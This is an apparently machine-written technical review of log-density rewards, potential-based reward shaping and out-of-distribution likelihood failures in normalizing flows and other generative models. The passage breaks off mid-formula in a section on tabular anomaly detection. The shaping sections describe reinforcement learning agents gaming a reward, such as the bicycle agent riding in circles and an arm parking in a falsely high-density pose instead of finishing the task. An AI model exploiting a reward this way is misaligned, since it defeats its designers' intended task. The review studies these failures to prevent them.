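# Log-likelihood rewards and unfamiliar inputs in imitation learning and exploration

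## Density models, rewards and reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. Imitation learning means learning a task from recordings of someone who already does it. A density model trained on these recordings can provide the reward for reinforcement learning. It gives each situation a number that should be high where the situation resembles the recordings, and researchers can reward the agent with that number, usually after taking its logarithm. Researchers also train density models on the agent's own past experience and reward it for reaching situations that are improbable under the model, so that it explores. Both uses depend on the model's output for situations unlike its training data, where deep density models are not always reliable.

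### A peg and a hole

*Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti, 2020) simulates a robot arm that has to push a peg into a hole. The *state* s describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm and the peg. The *action* a is the command for the next moment, such as a velocity for the gripper. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Each attempt, or *episode*, starts with the arm at a random place some distance from the hole and lasts 40 steps. At every step the *reward* r is 0 if more than half of the peg is in the hole and −1 if it isn't. Success does not end the episode, so the arm does best by getting the peg in early and leaving it there.

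The agent tries to maximise its *discounted return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With the same γ on the peg task, an arm that never inserts the peg gets a return of about −33.1, and one that inserts it after 20 steps and holds it there gets about −18.2.

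A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect under some policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Many algorithms learn estimates of Q from experience and choose the action with the highest estimate.

The peg task is difficult because its reward is *sparse*. Nearly every state gives −1, so a near miss gets the same reward as an arm nowhere near the hole. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, a standard algorithm without demonstrations never found the hole. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a theoretical reason for this kind of failure. When the initial Q estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the state and action space to reach the goal for the first time.

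So researchers add a second reward that gives guidance along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. The second reward can be based on demonstrations, with the arm rewarded for being where the demonstrator's arm went. It can also be an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience and not from success at the task, such as a reward for moving the arm into positions it has rarely occupied. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes intrinsic rewards in general as reward shaping. That fairly describes what they do, but it doesn't mean they all have the guarantee described below.

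### Density and log-density

If a quantity can take only finitely many values, a model can assign each value a probability, which is at most 1. For a continuous quantity, such as the position of a gripper, the model assigns a *density*, which is probability per unit of length (or area, or volume) and can validly exceed 1.

If the demonstrations spread the gripper's height evenly over a band one centimetre wide, the density inside the band is 1 per centimetre, because the total probability is 1. The same density is 100 per metre, or 0.1 per millimetre. The natural logarithms are 0, 4.6 and −2.3. The sign of a log-density therefore depends on the units and can't be used to tell whether a state is likely. Changing the units can shift the log-density much more when there are many dimensions. In the work of Wu and colleagues, states and actions together had around 30 coordinates. If 30 independent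 coordinates are each spread evenly over a tenth of a unit, the density is 10³⁰ and the log-density is about 69.

Most density models learn by *maximum likelihood*. Given training examples x₁, …, x_N, training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to make the sum

log p_θ(x₁) + log p_θ(x₂) + … + log p_θ(x_N)

as large as possible. For a one-dimensional bell curve a textbook calculation gives the answer: centre the curve on the average of the data and give it the variance of the data. A neural network gets there, approximately, by many small adjustments. In either case the density has to integrate to 1 over the whole space, so whatever the model adds at the training examples it must take away somewhere else.

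A *normalizing flow* is a density model that starts from simple noise, usually from a bell curve in many dimensions, and bends it into the shape of the data through a series of invertible steps. Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker (2019), in *Normalizing Flows*, give as its attraction that the density of any new point can be computed exactly, which two other popular kinds of generative model, generative adversarial networks and variational auto-encoders, do not allow. The calculation rests on the change-of-variables formula. If f is the function that carries a data point y back to the noise it came from, then

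p(y) = p_noise(f(y)) · |det Df(y)|

The first factor is the density of the noise at f(y), the point to which f maps y. The second factor, the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives of f, corrects for changes in volume. Where the flow squeezes a large region of noise into a small region of data, the same probability occupies less space, so the density is higher. For example, if one-dimensional noise z follows a standard bell curve, its peak density is about 0.40. If the flow shrinks it tenfold, so that y = 0.1z, then f(y) = 10y, the correction is 10, and the peak density becomes about 4.0. The log-density of y is the sum of the logarithms of the two factors, and maximum likelihood training increases that sum at the training examples.

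*Autoregressive* models, the other common design in this field, break an input into a sequence and multiply the probabilities, or densities, of each element given the ones before it. The flow in the peg experiment combines both designs. It shifts and stretches each coordinate by amounts that depend only on earlier coordinates, so the determinant is the product of the stretches, which is quick to compute.

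### Bonus or potential

There are two ways to put a log-density p into the reward, and they behave very differently. The first is a *per-step bonus*:

r + k log(p(s, a) + b)

The second uses the log-density as a *potential* Φ and pays for the change in it between one state s and the next state s′:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = k log(p(s) + b)

The scale k sets how much the log-density counts against the task reward. The inner offset b is a small constant that stops the logarithm from running off to minus infinity where the density is close to zero. (Some methods add a further constant outside the logarithm, and the numerical choice of all three turns out to matter.)

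If the arm stands still for all 40 steps at a spot where k log(p + b) equals 5, the discounted bonus totals about 166 with γ = 0.99. The potential-based reward is 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 per step. If the arm instead moves to this spot from one with potential 0 and then straight back, the potential-based reward is 4.95 on the way in and, after discounting, −4.95 on the way out.

In the peg task, this difference can easily lead to failure. Holding the peg in the hole earns 1 more per step than holding it anywhere else. Under a bonus with k = 1 and a negligible b, that advantage disappears if the arm finds another pose whose log-density is higher by 1 (a density about 2.7 times as high). If the arm can reach such a pose as quickly as it could reach the hole, staying there earns at least as much as completing the task. The bonus can also distort behaviour when episodes can end early. *When LLM Reward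 Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes, since an agent that finishes the task stops collecting them.

In a standard cautionary example from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal, rewarding it for heading the right way without penalising it for heading the wrong way. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back therefore give +2 − 1 = +1, and without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip gives −2, as it did before shaping.

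### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalized this repair in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. If the added reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved a partial converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that lacks this form may produce suboptimal policies.

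The reason is a cancellation. Write out the discounted shaping rewards along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Equivalently, shaping lowers the optimal Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a, so the best action in s stays the same.

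*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions that practitioners tend to overlook. The potential must be bounded, which a bare log-density is not, but the inner offset helps by giving the potential a lower bound of k log b. In tasks with an end state, the potential is usually set to zero there. The peg task has only a time limit, and after 40 steps with γ = 0.99 the leftover term is still about 0.67 Φ(s₄₀). An agent that optimises for exactly 40 steps therefore has some incentive to finish in a state of high potential. A learner avoids this problem if it treats the time limit as an interruption and estimates the return that would have followed. The theorem also covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. A potential that also depends on the action needs a correction when the agent chooses actions.

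The proof does not require Φ to be a good potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states explicitly that the ordering of policies is preserved even if the potential is wrong. When the potential comes from a density model that overrates unfamiliar states, this guarantee protects only the optimum. A bad potential can still slow learning arbitrarily and steer exploration away from the useful parts of the state space, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns.

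Wiewiora proved that, for agents that keep their Q estimates in a table, shaping with Φ leads to the same updates as starting an unshaped learner with Φ(s) added to its initial estimates. A falsely high potential for a state therefore acts like an initial estimate that is too high. The agent visits the state, finds it worth less than expected, and lowers the estimate. This correction works with a table, though slowly. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, where correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

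In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how shaping rewards that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy affect learning. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to a goal, and they changed only the reward between conditions. On a map with a line of lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance, which the theorem covers equally well, gave no detectable gain and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, the same mistake as in the bicycle example, and no agent learned the task in 20 runs. These are small worlds with hand-made potentials, and that bonus is not a log-density. Still, the comparison is clean and suggests that the form of the reward can matter more than the information in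 it.

### What training leaves open

Maximum likelihood raises the density at the training examples. It sets no direct target for the density at any other input, and the requirement that the density integrate to 1 constrains it there less than one might expect. In the earlier example, the training data spread over a tenth of a unit in each of 30 coordinates. A model could give twice the density of the training data to a second box, half as wide in every coordinate, somewhere the demonstrator never went. That box would contain only about two billionths of the total probability, so it would barely affect the training objective.

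That is only arithmetic, and a trained network need not behave so badly, though deep image models do sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their training images. An agent also visits many states where the model could be wrong. With a different kind of learned potential, Wu and colleagues' real robot arm needed about 200 episodes of 100 steps, or some 20,000 steps, to find a good policy, and many of those steps were clumsy and unlike anything a demonstrator would do. The learning algorithm then reinforces whatever behavior earned a high reward. The practical risk depends on whether agents reach states with falsely high density and whether the reward is designed so that staying there increases the return.

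## Image models that rate unfamiliar images above their training data

Much of what researchers know about falsely high density comes from small images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on one image dataset and computed the likelihood of images from another. For several standard pairs of datasets, the models assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to images from the training dataset, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

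### The 2018 experiments

The main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. One copy was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on unfamiliar images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Another copy was trained on FashionMNIST's greyscale pictures of clothing, with MNIST's handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images.

Researchers usually state an image's likelihood in *bits per dimension*, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues measured these averages:

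| Glow trained on | Its training images | New images from the same collection | Unfamiliar collection | One flat colour | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

Dividing by the number of dimensions makes the gap look small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). House numbers score 1.075 bits per dimension higher than new CIFAR-10 photographs, which is about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,290 *nats* (units of the natural logarithm). In the peg task, success earns 1 more per step than failure. If a designer used the model's log-density as a per-step bonus with k = 1, an average house number would earn 2,290 more per step than an average CIFAR-10 photograph, and a flat grey image about 6,100 more.

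The whole distribution of log-densities for SVHN lay to the right of the one for CIFAR-10, so the result did not come from a few odd images. The same thing happened with RealNVP, an older flow, and with two models of quite different design, the autoregressive PixelCNN and a variational auto-encoder. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA images. One trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 a modestly higher one.

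The models failed when the training images were varied and the unfamiliar ones were plain, but not when the two were swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, and one trained on MNIST did the same with FashionMNIST.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN images had higher likelihoods throughout.

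### The same mean and a smaller spread

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the source of the extra likelihood by separating the flow's log-density into its two terms, one for the noise and one for the change in volume. The noise term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, but the volume term was clearly higher, which made SVHN's total likelihood higher. They then built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, and the SVHN house numbers still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images.

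This simplified model is easy enough to analyse. Let p* be the distribution of the training data and q that of the unfamiliar data. The question is when q has the higher average log-density under the model p. Expand log p(x) to second order around a point x₀, and suppose that both distributions have their mean there. The constant terms cancel, the first-order terms vanish, and what remains is

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) }

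Here ∇² log p(x₀) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves, and Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the unfamiliar data q and the training data p*. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so the second derivatives are negative. If q also has the smaller variance, the product is positive and the model gives the unfamiliar data a higher average log-likelihood than the training data.

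A model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to its training data, even when it fits the training data perfectly. For example, if the model is a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, the training data have an average log-density of −1.42. Data with the same mean but half the variance average −1.17, because they tend to lie closer to the peak. The difference is only 0.25 nats, but it adds up to 768 nats over 3,072 independent dimensions.

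For CIFAR-10 and SVHN the means are close, and the summed pixel variances in the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 against 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. In the simplified Glow the difference in average log-density becomes

(1 / 2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the α's depend on the trained weights. Squares can't be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are, barring degenerate cases. That would explain why neither the ensemble nor early stopping made a difference.

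If lower variance explains the higher likelihoods, then reducing the variance of a set of images should raise their likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by pulling every pixel towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge. It treats the model's density as a single rounded peak and, strictly, applies only to the version of Glow with a constant volume term. It predicts the correct sign for the pairs they tested, but it does not explain why the volume term of an ordinary Glow is higher for house numbers.

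### High density, little probability

High-dimensional geometry partly explains how a model can assign such high density to images of house numbers and still be a decent model of CIFAR-10.

For a standard bell curve in 100 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the centre is r²/2 lower than at the centre. Each coordinate of a random sample contributes 1 to r² on average, so r² is about 100 and the sample lies about 10 units out, where the log-density is about 50 nats below the peak. That gap varies between samples with a standard deviation of only about 7 nats, so in practice no sample comes anywhere near the centre. The density there is about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as at a typical sample, but the region near the centre has very little volume.

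The region where the samples do fall is the *typical set*. Formally, it contains the points whose negative log-density lies within a small ε of its average, the entropy of the distribution. For the standard bell curve in d dimensions the condition reads

½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε

which describes a thin shell of radius √d.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that unfamiliar images with high likelihood lie outside the typical set, the region where nearly all of a model's samples fall. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian also has high density but lies outside the typical set. They point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on the FashionMNIST model, but that model has never been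 seen to generate one.

Their test averages the negative log-density over a batch of images (or a single one) and compares the result with the average for the training data. Images count as unfamiliar if the result is much higher or lower than that average, so a suspiciously high likelihood no longer passes. The threshold comes from repeatedly resampling held-out images.

The geometry shows that a falsely high density need not cost the model much probability. It doesn't say why house numbers in particular should benefit. Nor do they sit near the centre of the noise in an ordinary Glow, since their noise term is slightly lower than that of CIFAR-10. The test has a blind spot too: Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, note that unfamiliar data can have much the same log-density as the training data and still be very different. (OOD stands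 for out-of-distribution, the technical term for unfamiliar data.)

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) applied the same contrast between density and probability to single images, using a measure called the *local intrinsic dimension*. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining on the surface the model has learned. Flat-colour images, for example, vary in three directions out of 3,072, one for each colour value. A region this thin can have a very high density and contain almost no probability. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, summarise the method as treating an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. This fits the flat grey image very well and suggests that plainness itself raises the likelihood.

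### Simple images and low entropy

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tested that idea on a dozen image datasets, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Flat-colour images had the highest likelihood, followed by three greyscale datasets with large black backgrounds. Traffic signs and other busy colour photographs had lower likelihoods, and random noise had the lowest.

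They also varied complexity directly by averaging the pixels of pure noise images in blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels wide. The largest block covers the whole image and turns it a single colour. The likelihood rose each time the blocks got larger. None of these images resembled anything in CIFAR-10, so familiarity can't explain the rise.

The measure of complexity for ordinary images was file size after lossless compression, with smaller files counting as simpler. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and stronger than −0.75 for those trained on FashionMNIST. A PNG compressor would therefore rank the images in these collections in nearly the same order as the CIFAR-10 model.

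The correction is a subtraction. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both the negative log-likelihood and the compressed size L in bits per dimension. A high S means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does, relative to what is normal for familiar images.

The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood alone scored 0.083 on SVHN, and S scored 0.950. On flat colours, the AUROC rose from 0.024 to 1.000. The gains were smaller for collections that resemble CIFAR-10, such as CIFAR-100 (0.582 to 0.736). With an improved PixelCNN, the correction slightly lowered the AUROC on one set of natural photographs (0.642 to 0.589).

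Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a reason why simplicity should matter. For data from any distribution Q, the average log-density under a model P_θ splits into

E_Q[log p_θ(y)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model fits Q. The entropy H(Q) measures how spread out Q is and does not depend on the model. The model can fit unfamiliar data badly and still assign them a higher average log-likelihood than its training data, provided their entropy is low enough.

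For the bell curve in 100 dimensions, suppose the model matches its training data exactly and the unfamiliar data have the same centre but half the standard deviation. The training data have an entropy of 141.9 nats and a divergence of zero, so their average log-density is −141.9. The unfamiliar data have a divergence of 31.8 but an entropy of only 72.6, so their average is −104.4, which is 37.5 nats higher even though the model is perfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also use Chebyshev's inequality to derive a bound for individual cases, which implies here that the unfamiliar point has the higher density in at least 96% of randomly drawn pairs.

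The same decomposition explains why subtracting a second log-density works. In the difference log p_θ(y) − log r(y), where r is a reference model, the H(Q) terms cancel on average. Serrà and colleagues used a compressor as r. Others have used a model of the background or a model trained on millions of unrelated images.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is very hard in so many dimensions. A later experiment in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) indirectly supports their argument. Kim and Yoon added a little random noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and scored them with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Without the noise, the Glows ranked SVHN images above images from the datasets they were trained on. Once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01 on a pixel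 scale of 0 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels out of 256, the AUROC was close to 1, meaning that the Glows ranked nearly all the SVHN images below those from their own datasets.

### What flows learn from neighbouring pixels

An entropy formula applies to any model, whereas *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what flows compute.

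Glow and RealNVP consist of *coupling layers*. Each layer leaves some of the pixel values alone and uses them to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the others:

x_new = (x + t) · exp(s)

The log-density includes the sum of the s values as its volume term, so training pushes s up. But a large s also magnifies x + t, and the noise density is low far from zero. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where x + t is close to zero, which means −t is a good prediction of x. As a result, an image has a high likelihood when some of its pixels can be predicted from the rest.

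The usual design keeps pixels fixed in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and a model can predict it from them without having learned anything about clothing or animals. A small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST easily predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, and its s values were largest in the background and in patches of even colour. This explains why the volume term favours plain images, which the 2018 analysis left unexplained.

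Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with top and bottom halves, so that neighbouring pixels could give little help. The flow had trained only on clothes. Its first layer predicted the hidden half of a digit poorly, as one would hope, but the later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly. Their explanation is that an early layer encodes information about one half of the image in the other half, and the next layer decodes it, a process that works for digits as well as for shirts.

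They also trained flows explicitly to tell two image collections apart, and these gave one collection a high likelihood and the other a low one. So the architecture can represent the difference, but flows trained by ordinary maximum likelihood don't learn it. Narrowing the networks that compute s and t made a flow trained on FashionMNIST better at rejecting MNIST. Training flows on high-level features from another network instead of on pixels also helped.

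The coupling-layer explanation is the most convincing one for flows, because it predicts details of the computation that researchers can check. However, variational auto-encoders fail on the same pairs of datasets without having coupling layers, so their failure must have a more general cause, and low entropy is the natural candidate.

Flows have another defect, which appears even in two dimensions. A flow deforms its noise continuously and can't tear it, so if the noise is a single bell curve and the data form two separate clusters, the flow must leave some density between them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained a small flow on two such clusters. The training data had an average log-density of −3.25, and points in the empty middle were only slightly lower, at −4.87. When the noise had two peaks, the log-density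 in the middle fell to −40.11.

The next experiments used images from FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. In the simplest test, the training images showed only trousers and sneakers. Two-peaked noise raised the negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits under Glow from 1,372 to 2,680. But when Glow was trained with ordinary noise on only one kind of clothing, which should leave no gap between clusters, the figure was still only 1,792 or 1,595, depending on the clothing. Clusters therefore can't be the whole explanation. The remedy also requires someone to sort the data into groups beforehand.

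### Would a perfect density settle it?

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models won't solve this problem in general, which would mean that flaws in the models aren't its only cause.

They assume that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it is represented. The same photograph can be stored as red, green and blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness, and it is equally normal in both formats. But its density can differ between the two, because changing coordinates squeezes and stretches space just as a flow does.

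Perfect models of the same data can disagree about which point is unusual if the data are recorded in different coordinates. Suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, which is highest for large values. If x² is recorded instead, the density is 1 everywhere. If x⁴ is recorded, the density in terms of x is 1/(2x²), which is highest for small values. The points x = 0.3 and x = 0.9 have densities of 0.6 and 1.8 when x is recorded, but 5.6 and 0.62 when x⁴ is recorded, so the less likely point is 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

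Le Lan and Dinh show that this works in any number of dimensions. Replacing each coordinate by its cumulative probability, given the coordinates before it, turns a well-behaved density into a uniform one on a cube, where every point has the same density and the typicality test accepts everything. They also construct coordinate changes that rank the points by density in any chosen order, by altering just one coordinate. A change of units preserves the ranking because it shifts all log-densities by the same amount. Nonlinear changes can alter it, and a robot's designer makes such a choice when recording joint angles rather than the position of the gripper.

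A good objection to this argument is that it assumes the true density is positive everywhere. If no photograph in the CIFAR-10 distribution could ever be a house number, the true density of house numbers is zero in any coordinates. Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this objection and blame the models' poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the distributions didn't overlap and the model were perfect, the divergence would be infinite and the average log-density of SVHN would be minus infinity. Nobody observes this, so poor fit must be part of the explanation.

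The choice of model matters. Kim and Yoon tested ResFlow, a flow without coupling layers. Trained on FashionMNIST, it separated out MNIST by likelihood alone with an AUROC of 0.88, whereas Glow gave MNIST higher likelihoods than its training data. The comparison isn't exact, because Kim and Yoon enlarged the images slightly. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ResFlow did as badly as the other models, with an AUROC of 0.026.

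*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) largely reconciles the two positions. It starts from the classical lemma that the best score for telling two sources apart is the ratio of their densities. If the unfamiliar data are uniform in the chosen coordinates, their density is constant, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by the density of the familiar data, and a density threshold is optimal. House numbers are far from uniform in pixel space, where nearly every point is noise. The ratio of two densities also stays the same under any change of coordinates, because both densities are multiplied by the same volume factor, which cancels.

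Poor fit probably explains why today's image models rate house numbers above their training data. But the coordinate argument shows that a better fit doesn't guarantee, in general, that a model will rate unfamiliar inputs lower. Anyone who uses a log-density on its own is therefore making an assumption about what those inputs will look like.

### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on the same ResFlow. Each column of the table gives the AUROC for one pair of datasets, with the training dataset first.

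| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | FashionMNIST / MNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density alone | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Minus compressed size | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Ratio to a second model | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Noise scaled by similarity | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
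| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older corrections all fix the problem on the best-known pair of datasets, but each fails on another. Subtracting the image's compressed size and using the likelihood ratio both ruin results for the MNIST model, which had no problem before correction. Typicality does worse than chance on celebrity faces. These scores also only have to rank images collected in advance. A reward has to be more reliable, because a learning agent seeks out whatever input scores highest.

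Kim and Yoon's own method, in the second-to-last row, builds on the entropy argument. It uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to turn the test image into a list of features and find the most similar training image. It then adds random noise to the test image, adding more when the similarity is lower, and computes the log-density of the result. Unfamiliar images therefore get the most noise, which lowers their likelihood.

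That works very well, but the flow seems to contribute little. Similarity alone does at least as well on every pair in the table. A variant that gives the flow only the noise, without the image, reaches an AUROC of 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the flow is in effect measuring the amount of noise, which the similarity score sets. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim to beat similarity. When they tested artificial similarity scores that separate the collections only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76, adding the flow raised it to between 0.78 and 0.82. But they used models trained on SVHN for this test, and the log-density of those models alone scores above 0.99.

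Montazeran and Köthe score images using a flow's gradients instead of its likelihood value. For each layer of a Glow, they compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's parameters, which shows how strongly a new image would change the model if training continued on it. Unfamiliar images tend to produce larger gradients. Their new finding is that Glows stopped early in training mostly do as well on this score as fully trained ones, or better, with a near-perfect AUROC on almost all the pairs they tried. The 2018 result on early stopping concerned the likelihood itself, so this finding doesn't contradict it. The score requires a backward pass through the network for every input and lacks the simple meaning of a log-density.

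Järve and colleagues still use a density, but over a classifier's features instead of the images themselves. They ran the training images through an already trained image classifier and fitted a diffusion model (a model that learns to remove noise step by step) to the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. With an extra calculation, the diffusion model gives a log-density, which again splits into a noise term and a volume term.

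This worked well on CIFAR-10, where the full log-density reached an AUROC of 0.933 against SVHN and the noise term alone reached 0.939. Averaged over datasets that differ clearly from CIFAR-10, the full log-density scored 0.917 and the noise term 0.925, compared with 0.935 for the best of six established detectors. The features come from a classifier trained on labelled objects, so they reflect an image's content more than its smoothness, as Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended.

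It did not carry over to a larger problem. On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 categories, the full log-density scored 0.638 on clearly different collections and 0.522 on similar ones, the latter barely better than guessing. The best established detectors scored 0.939 and 0.837. A bell curve fitted to the same features, without modelling the correlations between them, scored 0.772 and 0.709. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 categories.

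## Whether the failure carries over to robot states

The image failures involve hundreds or thousands of pixel values. A robot's state is usually much shorter, perhaps ten to thirty numbers for joint angles, joint speeds and the position of an object. In length, it is closer to a spreadsheet row than a photograph, and researchers have tested density models quite thoroughly on such *tabular data*.

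Early results were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues took two particle-physics datasets, each divided into signal and background events, and trained a RealNVP flow on one class at a time. The flow always assigned the other class a lower average log-density, as it should, but the values for the two classes overlapped considerably, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.88. An AUROC of 0.71 means that the flow gave the unfamiliar event the higher log-density in 29% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar event.

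### The 47 datasets

Overlap of this kind could come from a flaw in the density model, or the two classes could be hard to tell apart. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing a flow with other detectors on the same data. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard anomaly detection collection that includes data on card fraud, thyroid disease and spam. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, and none contains robot states.

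On each dataset, they trained a flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. The score was the log-density, with low values counting as anomalous. The flow was NICE, an early design whose coupling layers shift coordinates without stretching them, so the volume term is the same for every input. They also ran thirteen other detectors on the same data, six classical and seven based on neural networks.

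NICE ranked first, with a mean AUROC of 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up. It scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465), and below 0.6 on only four others. More elaborate flows did no better. RealNVP averaged 0.848, and a masked autoregressive flow, the type used in the peg experiment, trained stably on only seven of the 47 datasets and scored lower than NICE on five of those.

Kim and colleagues also gave the failure a formal definition. Let A₀ be the flow's AUROC and A₁, …, A_k those of the comparison detectors. The failure occurs on a dataset if

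(share of detectors with Aᵢ > A₀) > β, and

(smallest Aᵢ − A₀ among those detectors) > γ

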